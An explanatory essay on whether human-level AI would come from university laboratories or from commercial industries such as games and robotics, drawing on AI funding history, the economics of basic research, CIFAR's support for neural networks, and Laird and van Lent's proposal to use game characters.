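# Would strong AI come from universities or from rich commercial industries such as games and humanoid robotics?

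## The question and what would count as an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people do with their minds, such as understand language, learn, reason and solve problems. Since the field began, many of its researchers have hoped to build a machine as generally capable as a person. Around 2000, people who expected such a machine disagreed about who would build it. Some expected it to come from university laboratories, where researchers could study intelligence for its own sake. Others expected it to come from industries that had large markets and a use for lifelike minds. The AI researchers John Laird and Michael van Lent had proposed computer games as the place to develop human-level AI, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected it to grow out of commercial robots.

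Lay people also argued about this on the technology forum Slashdot. On 31 March 2002, the user missingmatterboy's post *AI in Video Games vs. AI in Academia* pointed readers to a short interview with Ian Lane Davis, an AI researcher who ran a game studio. Davis had a doctorate in AI and robotics from Carnegie Mellon and had founded Mad Doc Software in 1999, according to Boston University's *Driving Itself*. One reader predicted that the first real AI, as opposed to ordinary software with some AI techniques in it, would come from entertainment, perhaps as a robot toy, a game character or a "love-bot". The reader argued that people love to play and will go to any length to invent new diversions, and that universities, armies and businesses lack that intensity. Another reader thought that academic research fed commerce and that commerce tested the research.

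The commenter who made the prediction offered no evidence and did not define a "real" AI or say what it means for one to "come from" an industry. The answer depends a good deal on both definitions.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced the phrase "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, which he did not object to.

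Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to hand back, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the symbols coming in are a story and some questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still does not understand Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook, paper) understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so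 that he contained the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

Forecasters, unlike Searle, use "strong AI" to mean a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, also called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question of who will build it is about abilities, so Searle's argument does not bear on it. He grants that the man in the room gives perfect answers and disputes only whether there is any understanding behind them. If the phrase had Searle's meaning and he were right, no one could produce strong AI by programming alone. The two meanings got mixed up early. An anonymous reader in missingmatterboy's thread explained "weak AI" as the belief that no program could ever really think or feel, which is much closer to Searle's own conclusion than to what he called weak AI.

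The forecasters' definitions are also loose. In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that general intelligence had always been the field's goal and that the later label "AGI" confused journalists into thinking the effort was new. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has slipped. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Caporal (2026) in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is more concrete than most definitions, but readers still have to decide whether plumbing and nursing count, which matters for anyone who expects strong AI to come from robotics.

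### Five things that can come from a place

An advance can come from a university or an industry in at least five ways. People there may have the idea, turn it into a method that works, make the hardware, build the first full system, or pay for the work. The method often comes years after the idea, from a different person.

Suppose that in 1990 a doctoral student at a public university publishes the idea that a program could learn a trade by guessing what a skilled worker will do next and correcting itself when it guesses wrong. For fifteen years nobody can get this to work on anything large. Then two engineers at a telephone company's laboratory find a way. Their method takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the cheapest source is a chip sold to people who play racing games. A start-up funded by an online bookseller buys ten thousand of the chips and builds the first machine that can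 learn any job a person can.

In the invented case, the university could fairly claim credit for the idea behind strong AI, the telephone company for the method, the games industry for the hardware, the start-up for the machine, and the bookseller for funding the last and most expensive step. The games industry's customers paid for the chip, though nobody in the industry was trying to build a mind. It seems too generous to count the chip as fulfilling a forecast that games would produce strong AI, because a forecast should be judged in the sense its author meant. The Slashdot commenter was plainly talking about the first full system, a toy or a character that is itself intelligent, and would have been wrong in this case.

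### Who pays, and for what

The places themselves fall roughly into five kinds.

| Setting | Who pays | How long they will wait | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Mostly public grants | The length of a grant, though renewals can add up to decades | Publications and trained students |
| State programme | A government, often its defence department | Five to ten years, if the politics hold | A capability the state wants |
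| Corporate research laboratory | A parent company, out of other profits | Years, until management loses interest | Papers, patents, now and then a product |
| Product industry (games, robots) | Customers | One product cycle | A product that sells |
| General-AI company | Investors or a parent company, later also customers | As long as the backers stay convinced | A general AI system |

The categories overlap, especially universities and the state. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US federal government supplied the vast majority of university research money in computing. A university laboratory differs from a state programme mainly in who picks the problem. In the 1960s the Defense Department's research agency ARPA, later DARPA, paid for Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that spent about a third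 of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. In 1983 the same agency announced the Strategic Computing Program, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. This time it specified what it wanted, which was an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing air battles at sea. About 60 percent of that money was for industry.

Corporate laboratories and product industries also differ, though both are called "industry". A corporate laboratory can work for years on something its parent company does not sell, while a game studio's programmers have to ship a game. In missingmatterboy's thread, Amit J. Patel wrote that academic researchers want good models and good theory for the long run, while game programmers want the player to have fun. To achieve that, he wrote, it may be enough to watch a hundred people play and write their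 strategies into the program.

General-AI companies played little part in the argument of 2000. As late as 2018, Brooks advised journalists not to expect much from groups that called their work AGI. He singled out a company in Eastern Europe, funded by one entrepreneur, that promised AGI within ten years but said it did not yet know how to do it.

### From Dartmouth to 2000

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It sought money for ten men to spend two months on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine, in principle, to simulate it. This founding document had two authors from universities, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College and Marvin Minsky of Harvard, and two from corporate laboratories.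 Nathaniel Rochester managed research at the computer maker IBM, and Claude Shannon was a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The four wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and small, but that the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

The Rockefeller Foundation gave less than McCarthy asked for. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that he requested $13,500 and that Robert Morison, a director at the foundation, offered $7,500 for five weeks, calling it "a modest gamble." (McCarthy (1987) remembered asking for $15,000, and doubted that the group spent all of what it got.) IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND, a think tank that the Air Force had set up, helped their own researchers to attend. The National Research Council says that the concept of AI originated in the private sector,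 which is a bit strong, since half the proposal's authors held university posts. It argues more convincingly that the foundation would probably not have listened to McCarthy without Shannon's name beside his, and notes that both McCarthy and Minsky had worked for Shannon at Bell Laboratories.

Corporate interest did not last, and around 1960 an internal IBM report recommended against broad support for AI. The military was already funding the field, and the Air Force paid for nearly all of the work on the Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program. Allen Newell and J.C. Shaw of RAND wrote it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and it proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research, and the agency provided most of the American support for AI from then through the 1990s.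 The main early centres were MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. For ten or fifteen years researchers could treat the money as free of any immediate purpose. That changed after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use, and after a scathing British review of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973.

National Research Council figures for the 1980s show how much "academic" AI depended on defence money. In 1984 the Defense Department provided 73 percent of federal funding for basic AI research and 92 percent for applied research. By 1988 its share had fallen to 59 percent for basic research and risen to 95 percent for applied research. In 2002 a reader in missingmatterboy's thread complained that "fifty years of DARPA funding" had produced no true intelligence. It had been closer to forty years, but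 the reader was right about who had paid.

Speech recognition is a real case where the credit splits much as it does in the invented one. In the 1970s the graduate students James and Janet Baker moved to Carnegie Mellon to work in a DARPA-funded speech programme. Most of their colleagues tried to give the computer rules of English and knowledge of the speaker. The Bakers instead used statistics, including the chance that any two or three words would follow one another, and a mathematical technique that owed much to engineers and statisticians outside AI. Their program soon did better than its rivals. They took the work to IBM in 1975, left in 1979 because they found IBM slow to sell anything, and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems, which relied partly on further DARPA contracts. In 1997 the company released a dictation program for ordinary speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. A university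 developed the method with defence money, a start-up made the product, and part of the idea came from people who did not think of themselves as AI researchers. The success was narrow, like that of every other AI system of the time, and none of the systems that the National Research Council reviewed in 1999 had shown general human intelligence.

### Neural networks, training and language models

The most capable systems of 2026 descend from "neuron nets," one of the seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the last layer gives the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat.

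Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training does that. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. For each example the training program measures the error, meaning how far the output is from the right answer, and then works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. This backward calculation is called backpropagation. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

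new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

Repeating these small steps over millions or billions of examples produces a network that does the task. The "deep" in "deep learning" refers only to the network's many layers and, as Brooks points out, not to depth of understanding.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given the words "the capital of France is," it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. The Bakers' word statistics did the same thing on a tiny scale. When a model has a long context and learns from a large part of the world's writing, predicting well requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of what looks like reasoning. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text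 and repeats. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions they can check, until it can hold a conversation, write software or operate a computer.

### Whether anyone has built it

In late 2026 companies build the most capable general models and most of the models that the research organisation Epoch AI lists as notable. People disagree about whether any of these is strong AI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there," though Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that the company made no official declaration. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds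 without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, still declined to call it AGI. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about prime numbers. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk declared superintelligence was here, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no robot could yet come close to what an eight-year-old does untaught. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies. Inc. Russia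 reported that the proof had passed independent technical checks, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised it. It also reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, which implies that he thinks it has not yet arrived.

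## The case for university laboratories

Two economists, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, made the best-known argument for paying universities to do research, in papers of 1959 and 1962. Neither was writing about AI. They argued that a profit-seeking firm does less basic research (research whose results are mainly useful for doing more research) than would be good for society, because it pays the whole cost and keeps only part of the benefit.

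Suppose a project costs 10 and its results are worth 30 in total to everyone who will ever use them. Most of those users are other firms and researchers, so a firm that did the work would collect only 6. It would lose 4, so it turns the project down, although society would have gained 20. In general, if a project costs C and is worth B, and the firm keeps a share s of the benefit, society gains whenever B > C but the firm gains only when s × B > C. Here s is one fifth, so the firm refuses every project costing 10 that is worth between 10 and 50. If it kept four fifths, as it might with an improvement to its own product, it would refuse only those worth between 10 and 12.5.

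*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why the share is so small. Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A firm that uses a discovery in a product reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take more of it with them. Selling the discovery is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its value until they know it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents only partly solve these problems. Arrow's example is the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. Someone who then tests related metals is also using the discovery and ought to pay for it, but no workable patent law could charge for every such use.

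A patent also works by stopping people from using an invention freely. Suppose a patent raises the firm's return in the example from 6 to 12, but shuts out so many users that the total benefit falls from 30 to 18. The firm now does the research and makes a profit of 2, but society's net gain is 8 instead of 20.

Arrow also thought that firms would shy away from research because it is risky. Nobody can fully insure it, since a firm insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. Early in a line of research, there is little basis for preferring any one approach, so it makes sense to try many and drop the worst as results come in. Researchers can only do this if they see one another's results, which competing firms prefer to hide. He concluded that the government, or another body that does not have to make a profit, should pay for research.

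Showing that firms do basic research badly does not show that universities do it well. Nelson's original paper gave a separate reason for universities to do it, because academics want to publish openly and people expect universities to let them. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still agreed with most of what he had written, but he no longer liked to explain universities as a response to "market failure". He had also assumed that basic researchers take little interest in applications, until he studied the transistor. At Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company, William Shockley's team had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley turned to basic science to understand why, and his theoretical work led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson puts computer science among the fields where researchers pursue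 understanding and practical use together.

Others criticise the argument or how people use it. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, complains that underinvestment is poorly defined and seldom measured. Nathan Rosenberg points out that established firms can treat basic research as a very long investment, and that some stumble into it while working on something applied (summarised in AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*). Terence Kealey rejects the case for public funding altogether because, he says, it rests on a false "linear model" in which technology follows from basic science. Nelson replies, in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, that the model does describe most fields badly, but that one can support public science without believing it.

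The potential value of strong AI probably matters more than any of these objections. If a project costing 10 is worth 3,000 to society, a firm that keeps only one fiftieth of the value still collects 60. A finished AI system is also easier to charge for than an idea, because a company can keep the model on its own computers and sell access to it. Arrow's argument is therefore strong for early ideas whose use nobody can foresee, but weak for the last step of building the machine.

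His paper also gives a reason to expect newcomers to take that step. A monopolist that earns 20 now and would earn 26 with a new invention gains only 6 from inventing it. An outsider who brings an equally valuable invention to a competitive industry could collect up to 26 in royalties, if the invention is a big enough improvement on what the industry already uses. This incentive favours a start-up with rich backers at least as much as it favours a university.

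### How neural networks survived

Defenders of universities also point to their patience. In the 1990s and early 2000s, most AI researchers had little interest in neural networks, and anyone who kept working on them needed an employer and a funder who did not mind that the work was unpopular.

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, gets the most credit of any funder. It supports groups of researchers who mostly hold university posts. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, its first programme, in 1983, was on AI, robotics and society, and Geoffrey Hinton was in the first cohort. Over the next decade its researchers contributed to computer vision and knowledge representation. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They wanted to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines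 "capable of learning in ways similar to humans" (proposal quoted in CIFAR, 2024). Hinton led the programme for ten years, and Yann LeCun was an early member.

CIFAR put about $10 million over ten years into the research programme it began in 2004, when hardly anyone else would fund this kind of work. DARPA had planned to spend roughly a hundred times as much on its Strategic Computing Program over the same length of time, before adjusting for inflation. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto won an image-recognition contest with the network called AlexNet, and large companies soon adopted the method. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* (Farrow, 2019) traces their collaboration to the 2004 programme.

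This is close to the kind of case Nelson and Arrow had in mind. The possible benefit was enormous, but a firm in 2004 would have struggled to say how it would collect its share. But CIFAR has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, and industry also supported neural network research. LeCun spent most of the 1990s at AT&T's laboratories, where he built networks that read handwritten cheques. Research on neural networks might well have continued without the Canadian money, though probably more slowly and with fewer people.

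Universities were just as patient with approaches that did not win. In the early 1980s John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on SOAR, a program that they hoped would serve as a basis for both human and artificial cognition. SOAR treats every task as a search for a sequence of steps from the current situation to a goal. When it does not know which step to take, it treats that choice as a smaller problem to solve, then stores the answer as a rule for later use (Nilsson 2010). Its developers had reached a ninth version by 2008. SOAR is about as direct an attempt at strong AI as universities have made, but the leading models of 2026 do not descend from it.

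This is consistent with Arrow's reasoning. If nobody can tell early on which approach will work, a sensible funder backs several and expects most to fail. But the CIFAR story does not show that academics had better judgement about neural networks than anyone else, since many other academics were ignoring them.

### Barto and Sutton

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn rewards by trying them, without being shown the right ones. Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton began studying it at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the late 1970s, when few AI researchers were interested. The US Air Force paid for the early work.

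The main difficulty is that rewards tend to come late. A player who loses a game after forty moves does not know which move to blame. Sutton's method, temporal-difference learning, has the program keep an estimate of how good each situation is, and correct the estimate as soon as the next situation arrives:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discount × estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

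The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 0.60, and one turn later at 0.70. With no reward yet, a discount of 1 and a step size of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.61. The later estimate is based on more information, so the program uses it to correct the earlier one. Over many games, the final results come to affect the estimates for the opening moves.

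Sutton received his doctorate in 1984 and published the full account of temporal-difference learning in 1988, while working at GTE Laboratories, a telephone company's research lab. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best human players. Barto and Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning came out in 1998, and they received the 2024 Turing Award in March 2025. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers.

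So the idea came from a university, with military money, and corporate laboratories helped turn it into a method. The work did receive patient support, but some of that support came from telephone companies and the Air Force.

### Nilsson's complaint

Few academics were trying to build strong AI, which is odd if universities were so patient. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that the field had first aimed for programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, but had drifted to "performance programs" that were good at one specialised task. He thought it was about to return to its original aim. He wanted "habile" systems, which would learn to use specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

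In another passage, which the programmer Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website, Nilsson blames a concern for "respectability". Researchers remembered that earlier promises had brought the field ridicule and did not want to risk it again. He says they therefore worked more on "weak AI", by which he means aids to human thought, and less on "strong AI" in the forecasters' sense.

Academic incentives also favour small, measurable improvements. A grant usually lasts a few years, a doctorate perhaps five, and a young professor has to build a publication record before the tenure decision. Researchers can publish a conference paper on a program that reads addresses two percent more accurately than the last one, but not on partial progress toward general intelligence, which nobody would know how to recognise.

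Funders added to the pressure. When Nilsson proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?", and he recalls that "general purpose" seldom satisfied them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) attributes much of the narrowing to the US government, which steered researchers towards benchmarks after the funding cuts of the 1980s. Benchmarks are fixed sets of examples on which anyone can score a program's accuracy. They made progress visible and helped newcomers join in quickly, but they also discouraged people from trying anything that would score badly at first. Arrow had already cited his RAND colleague Charles Hitch's view that government funders tend to avoid risky research. Patience seems to have come from a few funders, including CIFAR, more than from universities or public funding in general.

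Some academics, including Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, reply that human-level AI was never a sensible goal. Nilsson reports their argument that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, that programs already outdo people at many tasks, and that "human cognition is not in short supply". He answers that people will keep trying anyway, partly to understand the brain and partly because employers would like something cheaper than employees. The second motive is strong, but it applies to companies rather than universities.

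A better reply is that the narrow work turned out to have broad uses. Academics built both AlexNet and the benchmark on which its results won people over. Predicting the next word, once a small technical problem in speech recognition, became the basis of the most general systems anyone has made. Nilsson was right that most academics had stopped aiming at strong AI, but he seems to have been wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about how much that mattered for the ideas. It had more effect on who would combine them.

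### What universities can still do first

Industry produced over 90 percent of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The realistic case for universities is that they can still be first with work that does not need the largest computers, such as new architectures (network designs), more efficient methods, theory and evaluation.

Nelson and Arrow's argument applies best to theory, because an explanation of why training works is useful to everybody and hard to sell. The case for new architectures also draws on Arrow's point about starting with many approaches. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* says that large technology companies have driven recent advances mostly by applying deep learning at scale, and that economies of scale and problems of collective choice may reduce the variety of research. When most tools and chips suit one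 approach and most colleagues work on it, it is hard for a single researcher to leave it, even if the field would gain from having more people on other approaches. University researchers face that pressure too, but they don't have a product that depends on the approach.

Gated DeltaNet is an architecture of this kind that AI companies adopted. Songlin Yang, then a doctoral student at MIT, developed it with two researchers from the chip maker Nvidia and presented it in 2025. A standard language model compares each new word with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Gated DeltaNet instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. For each new word, it finds related information in the memory, replaces part of it with the new information, and lets old contents fade when they no longer seem useful.

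Yang and her colleagues tested this design on models with about 1.3 billion parameters. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba used it in three of every four layers of Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters. A university researcher could develop the design first, with some corporate help, but it took a company to show that it still worked at sixty times the size.

The evidence on efficiency is more mixed. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. The institute is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, not a university, though it works closely with academics. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, OLMo 3 scores 78.1 percent in Stanford HAI's chart, while the other models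 score between 91.3 and 95.7. That is impressive for its size, but nearly catching up with fewer resources is different from being the first to build strong AI.

Evaluation may be the universities' most secure role. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the training code and dataset sizes of several of their largest systems, so outsiders have more reason to want tests that the companies did not write. Academics have written some influential ones. In 2023 a group based mainly at Princeton released SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. The next year OpenAI had software developers check the problems and published a cleaned-up set of 500, and AI companies then advertised their scores on it. Academics can change what companies work on by writing a good test, though writing a test does not produce a system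 that can pass it.

Of the five things a place can contribute, universities have the best claim to the idea and often share credit for the method. They rarely paid for the work. Their claim to the first full system is weak, and the openness that Nelson valued weakens it further, because a company with far more computing power can read a university's paper the day it appears.

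## The case for the computer games industry

John Laird, one of the three founders of SOAR, spent much of the 1990s looking for a customer who needed a program as capable as a person. He and Michael van Lent, also at the University of Michigan, decided that the computer games industry was that customer. They presented the idea at an academic conference in *Human-level AI's Killer Application* (Laird and van Lent, 2000). In a magazine version the next year, they again concluded that games were a good place to build human-level AI in small steps (Laird and VanLent, 2001).

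Like Nilsson, they complained that AI had split into specialised fields and lost sight of human-level AI. They thought this had happened because hardly any application needs human-level AI. A bank that wants to catch fraud is better off with a program that does only that, because it costs less to build than one as adaptable as a person. They also doubted that anyone could later assemble a general mind from these specialised parts. The field therefore needed an application in which generality was worth money.

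Laird's group had already tried working with the armed forces. A training exercise for four pilots can require more than twenty other aircraft plus air controllers, and staffing them all with people is very expensive. From 1991 the group worked with researchers at the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon on simulated pilots, and in 1997 they demonstrated simulated aircraft that flew without human help. But other researchers could not easily join in, because they would first have to learn military doctrine and work with costly simulators. Much of the funding also went to building and installing systems rather than to research.

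In late 1997 Laird and van Lent turned to games such as Quake and Starcraft, in which people act inside a simulated world. Chess and Go use only a few human abilities, but characters in these worlds could use almost any ability a person has. An ally has to understand what the player wants and adapt to the player's style. A minor character, such as a shopkeeper or a villager, has to hold a conversation, pursue goals and remember what has happened. Laird and van Lent thought these minor characters were the most promising, although at the time they were among the crudest and relied on canned replies. Each improvement would make a better game, so nobody would need to fund a "Manhattan Project" that produced nothing until the end.

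Games also suited researchers. A game cost $49.95, ran reliably and often came with a way to connect an outside program. A researcher could study planning and memory without first building a robot or hiring a team of vision specialists. Somebody else had built the game's world and millions of people used it, which largely answered the common criticism that researchers leave out of a simulation whatever their programs can't handle.

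Laird and van Lent gave six reasons to take the industry seriously:

1. Developers were starting to recognise that they needed human-level characters.
2. Studios competed on technology and brought out thousands of games a year, so an advance would spread quickly.
3. Developers kept up with new techniques, and many teams already had an "AI programmer".
4. The industry was large, and by their account people spent more on computer games than on films.
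5. Games hardware would soon provide cheap computing power. New graphics cards and consoles were taking over the drawing of images, which left the main processor free for AI, and consoles might have dedicated AI chips within five years.
6. Developers needed academic help, because their existing methods gave an illusion of human behaviour only in very limited situations and would not scale up.

They admitted that the industry lacked "significant research funding", although some military money was reaching it and a few of the biggest companies had opened research centres. They also wrote that a studio could not afford more than one man-year of work on the AI for a game. This is a serious problem for the argument, because if a thousand studios each did one man-year of AI work a year, the total would be a thousand man-years, but divided among a thousand separate games.

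They proposed a partnership in which academics would do much of the research, with help from students, developers and players, and the industry would supply the worlds and eventually some of the money. Both men were academics, and they warned other academics that the industry would otherwise "push ahead without us". The Slashdot commenter, by contrast, expected entertainment companies to succeed where universities had failed.

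### A bot that thinks ahead

Laird's own work shows the kind of character he had in mind. The computer-controlled players, or bots, supplied with the shooting game Quake II were hard to beat because they reacted and aimed faster than any person. *Using a Computer Game to Develop Advanced AI* (Laird, 2001) describes a bot that tried to win by tactics instead. It collected weapons, retreated when weak and mapped the rooms it explored. It ran on SOAR and had more than 800 rules.

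The bot also anticipated its opponent's actions, a skill that Laird had noticed in expert players. Suppose it sees an enemy heading for a room with a first-aid box. The bot builds a model of what the enemy can see and applies its own rules to that position, which predicts that the enemy will take the box. It then simulates that step and applies the rules again. Because the room has only one door, it predicts that the enemy will leave the way it came in. After each simulated step, the bot compares how many rooms the enemy has crossed with how many the bot would have to cross to reach the same place. Once it finds a room where it can arrive first and hide, it goes there and waits beside the door. It stops predicting if the future becomes too uncertain.

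This reasoning works only against opponents who think roughly as the bot does, and people had to write all the rules. Running one bot also took a lot of computing power, up to 10 percent of the processor in a good home computer of the time.

### Players do not pay for intelligence

Laird expected that within two or three years better graphics would add so little to the experience that studios would compete on AI instead. This had still not happened in 2006, when he told The Economist, "We are topping out on the graphics," and asked what would improve games next (*When looks are no longer enough*, 2006). As an example of what he hoped games would be like in five years, he pointed to Façade, in which the player talks in plain English to a couple whose marriage is failing. About six months later Sony launched the PlayStation 3, and studios went on competing over graphics. Rock Paper Shotgun's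 *Electric Dreams, Part 1*, which tells the story from the industry's side, concludes that Laird and van Lent's dream never came true and probably never will.

The best evidence for why it failed comes from Bungie, the studio that made the shooting game Halo. Two of its developers, Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer, gave a talk called *They're Random, Baby!* at the 2002 Game Developers Conference. In their notes for the talk, they warned anyone hoping to learn how to make enemies intelligent that "we don't know how to do that, but it sounds really hard". They offered advice on making enemies appear intelligent instead.

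Butcher and Griesemer, in *The Illusion of Intelligence*, compared what test players thought of weak enemies and tough ones:

| How intelligent were the enemies? | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

They summed up the result as "Tougher = Smarter". Rock Paper Shotgun reported that Bungie could get this effect just by doubling an enemy's health, the amount of damage it can take before it dies. Bungie usually brought in 25 to 35 people for a playtest, so 8 percent is two or three players and 43 percent is 11 to 15. These groups are small, and oddly the tough enemies drew fewer complaints that the game was too hard. Still, the difference is large, and no player called the tough enemies unintelligent.

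A studio can pay several programmers for two years to make enemies that plan, or it can change one number in an afternoon. If players notice about the same improvement, paying for the planning work is a waste of money.

Players also missed the intelligence that Bungie did build. In Halo, the small aliens called Grunts run away when their leader dies. At first nobody noticed, so the designers made every Grunt flee every time, waving its arms and screaming, and had some of them announce that the leader was dead. *They're Random, Baby!* estimates that even then fewer than a third of players connected the retreat with the leader's death. The team had also made enemies pause briefly between seeing the player and recognising a threat, much as a person would. Players thought the pause was a fault that made the enemies look stupid, so Bungie removed it.

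Laird and van Lent observed that many games let computer opponents cheat, by seeing through walls or getting extra troops, and that players hated it. They expected these complaints to push developers towards human-level AI. Bungie stopped its enemies from cheating by giving each one limited sight and hearing and a memory that could be wrong. But making the enemies fair did not require making them intelligent. Bungie ran 20 to 25 characters on about 15 percent of the console's processor, which is less than 1 percent each.

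Other studios used similar tricks. In the 2005 shooting game F.E.A.R., soldiers shout orders and their comrades appear to obey. Sturtevant, in *Video Game AI*, quotes an explanation that the program first decides what the squad will do and then picks words to match. An impressed player had thought the soldiers understood each other. IEEE Spectrum's *Bots Get Smart* says this kind of AI succeeds if it makes a game more entertaining. Damian Isla, who worked on the AI of Halo's sequels, likewise told an audience in 2008 that its purpose was to support "a player experience" (Kumar, 2008).

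A game character with a real mind might even make a worse enemy. Isla (2005), in *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, wrote that players should be able to explain and predict what a character does, and that level designers must be able to direct it so that the story works. A character as intelligent as a person could refuse to stand where the designer needed it. It could also make mistakes nobody had foreseen, and players tend to remember one ridiculous mistake better than an hour of sensible behaviour.

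### Who invented behaviour trees

The games industry produced at least one AI technique that others adopted, the behaviour tree, which organises what a character or robot does. A guard's tree might contain four options in order of importance: find first aid if badly hurt, fight if an enemy is visible, investigate if there was a noise, and otherwise patrol. Many times a second, the program starts at the top and takes the first option that applies. If the guard loses most of its health during a fight, it immediately switches to finding first aid. Each option can contain a smaller tree, so "fight" might break down into drawing a weapon, taking aim and shooting, in that order.

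Programmers had previously used finite-state machines, in which each behaviour has its own rules for switching to any other. With n behaviours there can be up to n² switches, so Halo 2's roughly 50 behaviours would allow up to 2,500. A programmer who removed one behaviour would have to check every switch that led to it. In a behaviour tree, each branch returns only whether it has succeeded, failed or is still running, so programmers can change one part without rewriting the others.

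In *Peer Review*, Brooks says that behaviour trees are now the basis of most video games and calls them a "descendant" of the subsumption architecture, a way of controlling robots that he published in 1986 while at MIT. In that architecture, simple behaviours run in layers and some can override others. If he is right, the games industry got one of its main AI tools from a university robotics laboratory.

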